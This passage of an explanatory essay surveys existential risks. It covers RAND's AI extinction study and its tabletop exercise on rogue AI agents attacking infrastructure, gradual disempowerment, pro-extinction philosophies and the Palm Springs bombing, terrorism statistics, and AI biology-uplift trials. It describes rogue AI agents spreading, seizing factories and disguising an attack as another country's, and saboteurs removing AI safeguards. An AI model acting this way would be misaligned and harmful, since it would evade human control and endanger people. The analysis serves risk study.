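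The study is useful because it makes the physical difficulty concrete. Most arguments about takeover include little detail on how a system would reach the last isolated village. But the study assumes that people are still free to isolate themselves and to resist. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI system that had already taken control could force some people to kill others, or take as long as it liked to kill the rest.

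The requirement that an AI intend to cause extinction is also open to doubt. It holds for the three routes RAND examined, which all need deliberate effort. But the pi machine might starve everyone unintentionally by covering the Earth's farmland with computers and power stations. That would take far more control over the physical world than any AI system has, so RAND's point about physical systems still applies.

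### An attack without a known attacker

RAND has also tested how American officials might respond to AI systems that are already out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players acted as members of a National Security Council committee advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

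The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learnt that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and didn't communicate, so the story has no grievance or declaration, despite the uprising in the title.

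In the first half, the players' advice depended on who they suspected. If China had attacked, it was an act of war, and the United States should prepare for a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in an international coalition against them. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down their networks. The players saw that the United States couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

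They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines quickly, since private companies own most of them and foreign companies make many of them. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted someone to work out its goals and how to communicate with it.

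An exercise like this can't show that such an attack is likely, because RAND wrote the scenario, but it does show what experienced people thought they would be missing. It may have been too easy, since after a week the organisers told the players who the attacker was. A real rogue system could keep its enemies busy by making its attack look Chinese or American. After the much smaller Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI came forward within days to say that the agents were its own, but a hostile government that had lost control of its agents might say nothing.

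### Losing influence without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control of its future without an attack. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces people in these roles, that incentive weakens, and strikes and boycotts become less of a threat. This requires neither hostile AI systems nor a sudden breakthrough. A firm that kept its human staff after its rivals had replaced theirs would lose customers, and a government that did the same might fall behind its enemies.

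*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes a gradual AI takeover as an unintentional risk that arises from the combined actions of many agents. In one version it traces, AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. In 1863, Samuel Butler imagined a similarly slow and peaceful human decline.

Researchers disagree about whether this could go as far as permanent disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a large assumption, because AI companies need customers, investors and a fairly stable society, and mass unemployment could threaten all three. As long as elections matter, people could also vote to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. But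 if AI firms came to sell mainly to each other and to governments, they could manage without most human customers, and people who no longer earned anything would depend on the goodwill of those who did.

The measures RAND's players wanted would help little here, because there would be no attacker to identify and no obvious moment to shut anything down. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and much more research into how to keep human influence strong. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might make the problem worse. If AI systems could own property and did most of the valuable work, they might end up owning nearly everything even if they kept every contract they signed.

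## People who would choose human extinction

The slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen without anyone wanting it, but some people do want humanity to end, or wouldn't mind if it did. Some of them hope that people will stop having children, a few think it would be right to kill everyone, and others would be content for machines to take humanity's place. Press reports often fail to distinguish these views, which is especially unfair to the first group, most of whom would be horrified by the idea of killing everyone.

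### Having no more children

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, whose book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) rests on a comparison between existing and never existing:

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

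The second column contains the asymmetry. Suppose a couple decides not to have a child. Benatar thinks it is good that the child's pain never happens, even though no child is there to enjoy its absence, but he doesn't think the missing pleasure is bad, because nobody exists to miss it. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes the publisher's summary of one of his books: "Those who never exist cannot be deprived." He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone whose life goes well.

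Benatar argues that the asymmetry would explain two common reactions. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony, but that couples have no duty to have happy children. Nor do they grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

There are other explanations, though. People may have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits. Critics also object that Benatar applies two standards. He counts an absent pain as good even when nobody is there to enjoy its absence, but counts an absent pleasure as bad only if somebody is there to miss it. If he treated the two alike, a happy life could be worth starting. His argument also implies that a life of bliss with a single pinprick harms the person who lives it. Benatar accepts this, and argues separately that real lives are much worse than people believe.

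Benatar's argument does not lead him to endorse killing. He distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and someone who already exists usually has an interest in continuing to live, so death harms them. His argument also concerns what is bad for each individual, so it doesn't require minimising the world's total pain, and he needn't accept that killing one person is justified if it prevents several births. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that he has also expressed disdain for the more fascist elements of the antinatalist movement.

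The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American activist Les Knight launched in 1991, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Its supporters want people to stop having children so that other species can recover. As the movement's name indicates, they want extinction to be voluntary. *Agential Risks*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2016), notes that the movement rejects both violence and coercion.

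Neither Benatar nor the movement endorses harm to living people. Benatar acknowledges that the last generation would still suffer, since it would grow old with nobody younger to look after it. The larger difficulty is that voluntary extinction needs almost everyone to agree. If 99.9% of the world's population stopped having children, the descendants of the remaining eight million or so people could fill the world again. Someone who thinks extinction is urgent might therefore be tempted to pursue it without consent.

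### The benevolent world-exploder

The best-known argument for killing everyone comes from a philosopher who thought the conclusion absurd. Karl Popper had suggested in the 1940s that public policy should aim to reduce suffering, not to increase happiness. Negative utilitarianism turns this into a whole theory of ethics, and in 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart tried to show what was wrong with it. His argument, step by step, is this:

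1. Only suffering matters, so the right act is whichever leaves the least of it.
2. Everyone alive today will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, and so will any descendants.
3. A ruler has a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly.
4. Using it would cause no suffering and would prevent all the human suffering still to come.
5. The ruler therefore has a duty to use it.

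Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". The second step is hard to deny and the third is only a supposition, so a negative utilitarian who dislikes the conclusion must either change the first step or explain why the case has no bearing on real life.

Many change the first step by counting happiness but giving suffering more weight. Suppose one unit of suffering counts as much as ten units of happiness. Killing everyone is then wrong if the future would contain more than ten times as much happiness as suffering, and right if it would contain less. This is an improvement, but nobody can do the calculation that would settle whether humanity should survive. Others count only unbearable suffering, which doesn't help much because somebody will always suffer unbearably.

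The philosopher Matti Hayry, in *Exit duty generator*, tries to avoid the conclusion by counting frustrated needs instead of pain. These include the need not to suffer and the need for autonomy, which a ruler would frustrate by killing people who wanted to live. When an act would reduce some people's frustration by increasing other people's, Hayry calls for a fuller ethical analysis instead of adding up the totals. The ruler therefore can't justify killing by the totals alone, but much of the case against killing has to come from the fuller analysis.

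Other replies accept the first step but deny that anyone could act on it. No such weapon exists, and a real attempt would probably leave survivors in misery. Animals would go on suffering too. David Pearce, a British philosopher and negative utilitarian, would rather abolish suffering through biotechnology, and thinks talk of destroying the world makes this harder. Torres (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, expects a negative utilitarian to choose a weapon very likely to kill everyone over one that would make more people suffer. By the same reasoning, a negative utilitarian ought to reject most real weapons, since they would probably leave survivors suffering.

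Critics aren't much reassured by this, and they have a point. Somebody who refrains from killing everyone only because he would probably fail might change his mind when better weapons become available.

In *The World Destruction Argument*, the Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson points out that ordinary utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, face a similar problem. If a ruler could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, the total would go up, so on their view the ruler ought to do it. This doesn't answer Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism, but it makes the objection a poor reason to prefer the ordinary kind.

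The world-exploder kills every living person, and few if any academic defenders of negative utilitarianism would approve of that. A strong negative utilitarian, who thinks only suffering counts, has trouble explaining why the killing harms its victims, since nobody feels anything. Benatar can explain the harm because he thinks death is bad for the person who dies.

### Handing over to machines

Knutsson's happier beings needn't be human. Several people who work on AI have argued that machines could be better successors than humanity's descendants. Their view differs from the other two because they expect something of value to continue.

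Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, predicted that this idea would start a world war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divides people into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines he calls artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them because the machines might exterminate humanity. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful to defeat, the same reason for striking early as in Goldstein's model. De Garis expects the war later this century and thinks it could kill billions.

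De Garis's figure depends on extrapolating from the growth in war deaths up to the mid-twentieth century, but no later war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also has to assume that a dispute about research would divide the world into two armed camps, when most people might want the benefits of AI without taking either side. He doesn't call for this war, and he admits to being torn, but he sides with the Cosmists and so is willing to support a project that he expects to lead to an enormous number of deaths.

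Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should welcome a takeover by machines and prepare for it. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument that succession is inevitable: nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

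The last part is doubtful, because the more intelligent side often loses to one with more people, money or guns, and governments have sometimes restricted a dangerous technology without a world government. Even if Sutton is right that succession will happen, that doesn't make it good. To argue that it is good, he compares AIs to children, whom parents don't expect to control forever. But most parents would object if their children's independence required their own deaths. Sutton doesn't advocate hurting anyone, and the successors he envisions could include people who have augmented themselves with AI. His view therefore doesn't strictly require extinction, but it leaves open what happens to people who refuse to step aside.

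Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur and writer on AI, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. An unconscious machine that covered the planet with computers wouldn't qualify, because it would have no experiences worth having. Since nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, Faggella wants governments to coordinate and slow the race between AI companies. He doesn't call for violence either. But a successor could meet his standard without keeping people alive, and it isn't clear who would judge whether it had met it.

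Torres, who has since become a sharp critic of these ideas, calls them pro-extinctionist even when their supporters say that humanity would live on through its machines. Torres distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without successors. People who welcome succession fear only extinction without successors, so they can sincerely say they oppose extinction while accepting that our species would disappear. Torres also doubts that the change would be peaceful, since beings much more powerful than humans would have little reason to keep humans around. Torres adds that most people have not been asked whether they consent.

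The label "people who would choose human extinction" is fair to those who would welcome a world without people, but less fair to those who only expect one. Even so, anyone who would build an AI successor to humanity is open to the objection that people haven't consented to being replaced. Critics make the same objection to AI developers, whom they accuse of risking everyone's lives.

### What groups have wanted

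Most of these ideas come from individuals who have written books or given talks. Kallenborn and Ackerman are more concerned with groups, because one person would find it much harder to cause existential harm than several people working together. Members of a group usually need a shared ideology, and few ideologies justify such harm. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible candidates.

**Cathartic utopianism** is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Many believers wait for God or fate to destroy it, but the dangerous ones think they must start the destruction themselves, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Asahara Shoko, did. He turned the sect to violence after failing to win a seat in the Japanese parliament. Aum went on to seek chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. But members believed that people with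 "great karma" and people under the sect's protection would survive the coming world war, according to Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence whom Torres quotes.

**Extreme environmentalism** leads a few people to conclude that humanity, or at least its civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally conscious revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*. The Gaia Liberation Front went further in its manifesto, describing humans as an "alien species" and a cancer, and arguing for removing them from the planet altogether.

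Kallenborn and Ackerman also put Kaczynski in this category, though they see him as someone who would have been content to destroy civilisation and leave people alive. He is an awkward fit because his manifesto was mainly about human freedom. James Lee is a clearer case of environmentalist violence, though on a small scale. In 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes that would discourage people from having children, whom he called "future catastrophic pollution". Police shot him dead. Lee's goal of ending births was much the same as that of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, but he was willing to threaten people to achieve it.

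**Strong negative utilitarianism**, the view that Smart attacked, holds that ending all human life would be an act of kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no non-state actor had yet explicitly adopted it as a platform.

Aum and RISE, the groups that went furthest towards mass killing, both expected to survive and inherit the Earth, so they were aiming at something closer to the collapse of civilisation than to extinction. Other groups have wanted to die without killing everyone else. For example, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American sect, killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to board an alien spacecraft. Torres noted in 2016 that no notable group had wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. Strong negative utilitarianism is the motive most likely to lead a group to want both, because it gives its followers no reason to spare themselves.

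### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. It injured four people and killed Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, whom the FBI identified as the bomber. According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, an affidavit attributes the attack to his belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. An FBI official said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations".

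The second description is misleading. Bartkus supported efilism, a doctrine that emerged online in the late 2000s and takes its name from "life" spelled backwards. Efilists extend antinatalism from humans to every creature that can feel, and regard the end of all such life as a moral goal. This differs from nihilism, the view that nothing matters, because efilists think suffering matters more than anything else. Baumgartner takes this distinction from the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, yet still places the bombing among a series of attacks that officials call nihilistic. That grouping has some basis, because Bartkus's website included writings attributed to the gunman who killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, and other recent attackers have also admired mass killers.

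Bartkus called himself a promortalist, and analysts disagree about what that means. In *Murder of the Universe?*, Pozzoli (2025) defines promortalism as the view that it is desirable to cease to exist, and says that its supporters oppose harming others. Baumgartner considers promortalists more extreme than efilists because they think death is better sooner, with or without consent. Bartkus used the two terms interchangeably. The site attributed to him stated a preference for peaceful deaths, but also a hope of "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life", according to The Intercept.

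There is some evidence that a non-state actor had now adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform. The Los Angeles Times listed negative utilitarianism among the "hodgepodge of philosophies" on the site, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Ann Althouse (2025). A hostile opinion column, The American Spectator's *Fertility Clinic Bomber Provides a Glimpse of the True End Game*, quotes a passage in which Bartkus described himself and a dead friend as negative utilitarians. Efilism also seems to closely resemble the strong version of the theory, since the description of a Reddit group the site linked to called the suffering of conscious beings the greatest problem in the universe.

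But Rise to Peace (2025), a counter-extremism organisation, called the site's list of questions and answers a "word-salad of ideology", in which negative utilitarianism appeared alongside radical veganism and a form of anarchism. Bartkus also had personal reasons. He wrote of his grief for his friend and of having borderline personality disorder, and in a recording he said he was angry that he existed. All this makes it hard to know whether he would have attacked anybody without his stated beliefs, though it does not show that they were insincere.

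The site is easier to describe as a platform. Pozzoli describes a list of anticipated questions, a map of related ideologies, a bibliography for newcomers and an audio recording in which Bartkus said the attack was meant "to get people's attention". Bartkus chose a fertility clinic as a symbol of the wish to have children, and he tried to broadcast the explosion. This was terrorism in the ordinary sense, with a message for a large audience. The bombing alone couldn't have brought extinction closer, and the site's plan was to win the argument first and sterilise the planet afterwards.

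If the 2023 claim covers lone attackers, Bartkus's bombing is probably the first exception, although a messy one. Kallenborn and Ackerman define a terrorist actor as a non-state group "or even individual", which includes Bartkus. But the claim appears in a list of ideologies that might motivate groups, and Bartkus didn't found a group. If the claim covers only groups, it still stands, because efilism was a loose online following rather than an organisation with a common plan.

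People in that following disagreed about violence. The Reddit group had rules against violent speech, perhaps partly to satisfy Reddit, which has since banned the group. Gary Mosher, efilism's main promoter, posted a video denouncing the bombing. But the Long Beach Post's *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online* quotes an earlier video in which he said, "You want to make something go extinct? You have to kill the generation." He added that he didn't prefer violence, but that eggs would have to break. These remarks are incompatible with Benatar's insistence that existing people have an interest in living.

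Bartkus may have had help. In June 2025 prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State, with supplying materials for the bomb. They alleged that he had stayed at Bartkus's home for two weeks that winter and joined in experiments there. An FBI official said the two had met in antinatalist forums and shared a "belief that people shouldn't exist", according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports that the local U.S. attorney said Park had also tried to recruit others online.

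If the allegations were true, a group of two people with the same pro-extinction beliefs had cooperated on an attack, and one of them was looking for others who shared those beliefs. No court tested the allegations, because Park died in federal custody later that month.

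## How existential terrorism differs from ordinary terrorism

Bartkus wanted all life that can feel to end, but his bomb killed only him. He had a motive for existential terrorism without the means. Torres describes this kind of danger as a pairing of a tool with an agent, meaning anyone or anything able to choose its own actions. Destroying the world would take both a suitable weapon and an agent to use it.

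Torres imagines two worlds to show why agents matter. In world A, almost everyone has access to many weapons that could destroy the planet. World B has one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. But the people in world A are pacifists and those in world B are psychopaths, so world B seems more dangerous even though it has fewer weapons.

The pacifists in world A could still destroy it by accident. Torres points out that if 500 people each have a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is about 99% (1 − 0.99^500). World A has far more than 500 buttons, so its pacifists might not survive a decade.

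Most terrorists wouldn't deliberately cause human extinction, because their goals depend on humanity surviving. The Irish Republican Army could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society, and the Islamic State can't rule the Middle East if nobody lives there. Torres argues that an agent who deliberately causes extinction must be willing to die and must also want everyone else to die. Suicide bombers usually meet only the first condition, since they die to help their own side win.

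Motive affects which groups deserve attention. Counter-terrorism agencies normally worry most about groups with money, members and a record of attacks, but those groups tend to have supporters they don't want to kill. A small sect that has never hurt anyone could be a greater existential danger if its members came to want everyone dead. Motive also limits the choice of weapon. RISE, the Chicago group that hoped to repopulate the Earth, had no use for a weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

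### Three pathways to existential harm

Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might, intentionally or not, result in existential harm. This includes terrorists who want humanity to survive but could endanger it by accident, and it doesn't require the attacker to want an audience.

The words "or not" make the definition very broad, because almost any attack could contribute to a global catastrophe through a long enough chain of events. A crude assassination is ordinary terrorism in most years, but in a very tense one it might start a war between great powers. The definition is therefore useful only alongside a judgement of how many other things would have to go wrong for an attack to lead to catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman make that judgement for three pathways.

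The most obvious kind of existential terrorism is an existential attack. In a direct attack, terrorists use their own weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider engineered microbes, artificial superintelligence and self-replicating nanorobots, and think that only biotechnology is plausibly within terrorists' reach today. Living organisms can reproduce and spread, so a small group wouldn't have to deliver the weapon to everyone itself. Experts disagree about how long the remaining technical obstacles will last.

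Nobody has built a superintelligence or an all-consuming nanorobot, so the immediate risk of terrorists using one is zero. That risk would rise as soon as somebody built one. If building a superintelligence takes an enormous data centre, the person to worry about is a radicalised employee who already has access. If it takes only a laptop and an internet connection, almost anyone could do it. Safety standards wouldn't help much in either case, because a terrorist could ignore them.

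In an indirect attack, terrorists try to deceive or provoke governments into using their nuclear arsenals, because one stolen weapon couldn't threaten the species. Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off a war of this kind. The attackers would depend on frightened leaders reacting as planned, and probably on a crisis that had already begun. RAND's researchers thought some people would survive even if every warhead were launched, so such an attack could more plausibly cause the collapse of civilisation than extinction.

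In Kallenborn and Ackerman's second pathway, the existential spoiler, terrorists sabotage efforts to prevent a danger that comes from another source. If a large asteroid were heading for the Earth, a sympathiser inside a space agency could doom humanity by delaying the mission to deflect it, without directly harming anyone. In an interview with J.T. Stone, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (2023), Ackerman called spoilers "much more plausible" than attacks that cause existential harm directly. Another of his examples is removing the safeguards that keep an AI system from going rogue.

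Sabotaging efforts to protect humanity often takes no more skill than many terrorists already have, but it is very hard to time. If attackers disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another one a few weeks later. An asteroid discovered in 2022 is big enough to destroy humanity, but astronomers don't expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries, so stopping a deflection test this year might make no difference. Few terrorists would have a reason to attempt such sabotage. The exceptions include people with a narrower grievance, such as environmentalists who thought that engineering the climate would damage nature and didn't realise, or didn't believe, that humanity depended on the engineering.

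On the remaining pathway, systemic harm, the attackers may never have thought about extinction. They make the world less able to cope with some other danger, and Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways this could happen:

- **Blocked research.** After a biological attack, governments restrict the research that scientists would have needed to stop a later natural pandemic.
- **Diverted attention.** A major attack leads governments to spend their money and time on terrorism, as the United States did after 11 September 2001, and they neglect a worse threat.
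- **Overreaction.** A government removes the safeguards from a superintelligence so that it can hunt terrorists, or a long cycle of attacks and repression weakens many societies at once.

Attacks on the AI industry could do this kind of harm too. Someone who wanted to slow down a dangerous technology might destroy the work of the people trying to make it safe.

The pathways to existential harm require different motives, skills and circumstances. An existential attack requires people who want everyone dead, or at least want civilisation to fall, and who have extraordinary skill and resources. Spoilers need much less skill, but they usually need the same motive, and they always depend on a catastrophe that is already on its way. Systemic harm requires no existential motive. Its perpetrators can be fairly incompetent if circumstances are very unfavourable to humanity, but otherwise they would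 have to be much more capable.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of existential harm from terrorism is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Ackerman told Stone that he wouldn't lose sleep over it at the moment. This is a careful judgement by two specialists, but the only cases available are failures, and a group that succeeded might have little in common with the groups that failed.

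### Advice for governments

Even so, Kallenborn and Ackerman want each government to make somebody in its intelligence or police services responsible for the problem. This needn't be a separate unit, since it would have little to do most of the time. Those responsible would watch known terrorist groups with existential aims, factions with such aims inside other terrorist groups, and apocalyptic organisations that have not turned to violence.

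Watching peaceful believers is the most troubling part of this advice. Aum Shinrikyo was a religious organisation before it became violent, so ignoring such groups would miss some of the most important warnings. But most people who expect the end of the world will never try to bring it about, and a free society can't treat their beliefs as evidence of a crime. A reasonable compromise would be to investigate only when a group shows an interest in acting on its beliefs, for example by seeking dangerous materials.

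Governments can also protect the safeguards against other catastrophes. Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend looking for disaffected insiders in agencies that don't usually think about security, and having backups. If several countries could deflect an asteroid, sabotage in one of them would matter much less. Backups also protect against accidents, and they don't require anyone to decide in advance which sect is dangerous.

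Kallenborn and Ackerman also argue that all states have a moral duty to help each other against groups that threaten everyone, if only by sharing intelligence with their rivals. They recognize that governments could abuse this idea by claiming that torture or even mass killing is justified to save humanity, or by using the threat as an excuse for brutality they already had in mind. The possible loss is so large that it can seem to justify almost anything, as with an ultimatum that threatens extinction.

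### Why casualty figures don't settle the matter

Researchers can use terrorism's long statistical record, with caution, to estimate the chance of an enormous attack. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined about 9,000 deadly attacks since 1968. The attacks killed about four people on average, but a few killed hundreds or thousands. Above a certain size, death tolls followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the death toll made an attack rarer by the same factor.

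A power law allows far more extreme cases than a bell curve. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, Clauset and colleagues calculate that one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. They found no break in the curve between small attacks and the largest ones, and concluded that major attacks don't need a different kind of explanation from small ones.

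Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied the idea to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The power law fitted attacks that killed at least 10 people, and its exponent was 2.4. The exponent describes how quickly attacks of one exact size become rarer. For attacks of at least a given size, it falls by one, to 1.4. So if an attack kills at least 10 people, the chance that it kills *x* or more is

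(*x* / 10)^−1.4.

By this formula, an attack that kills at least 10 people has a probability of 300^−1.4, or about 0.0003, of killing at least 3,000, roughly the toll of 11 September 2001. In 1,000 attacks of at least 10 deaths each, the chance that at least one would kill that many is about 29%. Clauset and Woodard, who also tried other curves and allowed for uncertainty in the fit, put the chance of at least one attack that size in their forty-year period at 11–35%. The attacks of 11 September were exceptional, but the record of smaller attacks gave some reason to expect something like them.

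The same formula gives a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion that any given attack above the floor would kill 8 billion people. This figure is almost meaningless, although it looks very reassuring.

The main reason is that extinction would require a different mechanism. The curve summarises decades of attacks, mostly with guns and bombs, which kill people near them. An attack that caused extinction would have to involve something that spreads by itself or lead states to use their arsenals, and we can learn little about either from the frequency of car bombs. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that researchers lack proven models of how large attacks come about, and that this is a particular problem for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism.

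The estimate also extrapolates to 8 billion deaths, more than two million times the largest death toll in the data, so small errors in the exponent become large errors in the answer. Changing the exponent by 0.1, the margin of error Clauset and Woodard give, changes the answer about eightfold. They also couldn't show that a power law fitted better than two other curves, which might give very different answers for extreme attacks. Clauset and colleagues had rejected one of these, a log-normal curve, five years earlier.

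Other statisticians doubted the method even for attacks the size of 11 September. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that they questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent of each other, as the calculation assumes. Attacks in the same campaign clearly are not independent, and one attacker may imitate another. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) raises the wider problem of predicting rare events from history alone.

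Estimates of the chance of an extreme attack depend heavily on the choice of data. For biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism. The comparable figure above is 1.4. They calculated the chance that an attack would kill more than 5 billion people as (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014, which is about 20 million times the probability that the formula for all terrorism gives for the same death toll.

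Millett and Snyder-Beattie then assumed one attack a year, and a one-in-ten chance that an attack with 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction. This gave an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. They call the method naive, and the data behind it are thin. In one list they cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. The calculation also seems to mix injuries with deaths, since their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum's, which injured thousands but killed thirteen.

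They argue, reasonably, that uncertainty isn't reassuring, since past data can't reflect technology that doesn't yet exist and the true risk might be higher. It might also be much lower if vaccines and surveillance improve. They may still be right that preventing extinction could be a good use of money, but the argument for it has to come from biology and politics rather than the curve, because no database of attacks will ever include an extinction.

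### Whether AI makes terrorists more capable

AI could make terrorists more capable without giving anyone a new motive. Ackerman told Stone that it could be a force multiplier, because a few people would need a great deal of leverage to destroy humanity. The claim is plausible, but so far there is more evidence of terrorists using AI to save time than to do anything new.

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University reviewed this evidence in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They agree that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce and research on targets faster. They found much less support for the fear that chatbots will radicalise people in large numbers, and little evidence that a terrorist could use AI to develop a new and workable method of attack. Al-Qaeda put substantial resources into chemical, biological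 and radiological weapons before generative AI existed, and never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

Terrorists have usually been quick to adopt new ways of communicating but slow to adopt new ways of killing. While presidents and prime ministers were warning about weapons of mass destruction and cyber-attacks, attackers turned to knives and vehicles. The article in CTC Sentinel also warns that exaggerating the danger does harm. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. The invasion may be an example of the overreaction that Kallenborn and Ackerman worry about, because it was a response to a capability the terrorists didn't have.

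*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches a similar conclusion. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent. The brief quotes the CTC Sentinel article, so the two assessments aren't entirely independent. Byman and Subrahmanian add their own reason for caution about safeguards, which is that anyone can download hundreds of thousands of text-generating models, many from developers who had little incentive to restrict them.

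This reassurance partly depends on the attackers being ordinary terrorists. CSIS explains that terrorist groups avoid risky innovation because failure can destroy them and because guns and bombs already work well enough, which isn't true for someone who wants to kill everybody. Most groups also have supporters whom an uncontrolled epidemic might kill, but a cult or a lone nihilist may have none. Byman and Subrahmanian consider such people the greater danger in biological terrorism, and they are the same people Torres's test identifies.

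Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks modelled on the production of a virus. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

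Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they or outside forecasters expected.

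After seeing the data, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so AI probably helped them get further even if it rarely helped them finish. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because videos show how to do things that are hard to put into words.

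The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot in mid-2025 could turn any beginner into a biologist. It is much weaker evidence about existential terrorism. A group that seriously wanted to end humanity would look for trained people, as Aum did when it recruited scientists and engineers, and AI may help experts more than beginners because experts can recognise a bad answer. However, the trial gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, which a real group would have to obtain without attracting attention.

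AI companies sound more worried than the terrorism specialists. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the organisations that consider biological misuse one of the most important emerging risks to study. They also warn against using their own result as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models, including some specialised in biology, make fewer errors, and people are getting better at using them. Both sides could be right, because terrorism specialists look at what attackers have done, while developers have to think about what somebody might do with a model they haven't released yet. But a rising score on a biology test doesn't show that a group can carry out a project lasting months. Only further trials with newer models and more experienced participants could show how much closer groups have come to being able to do so.

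### Ordinary terrorism, existential terrorism and AI takeover

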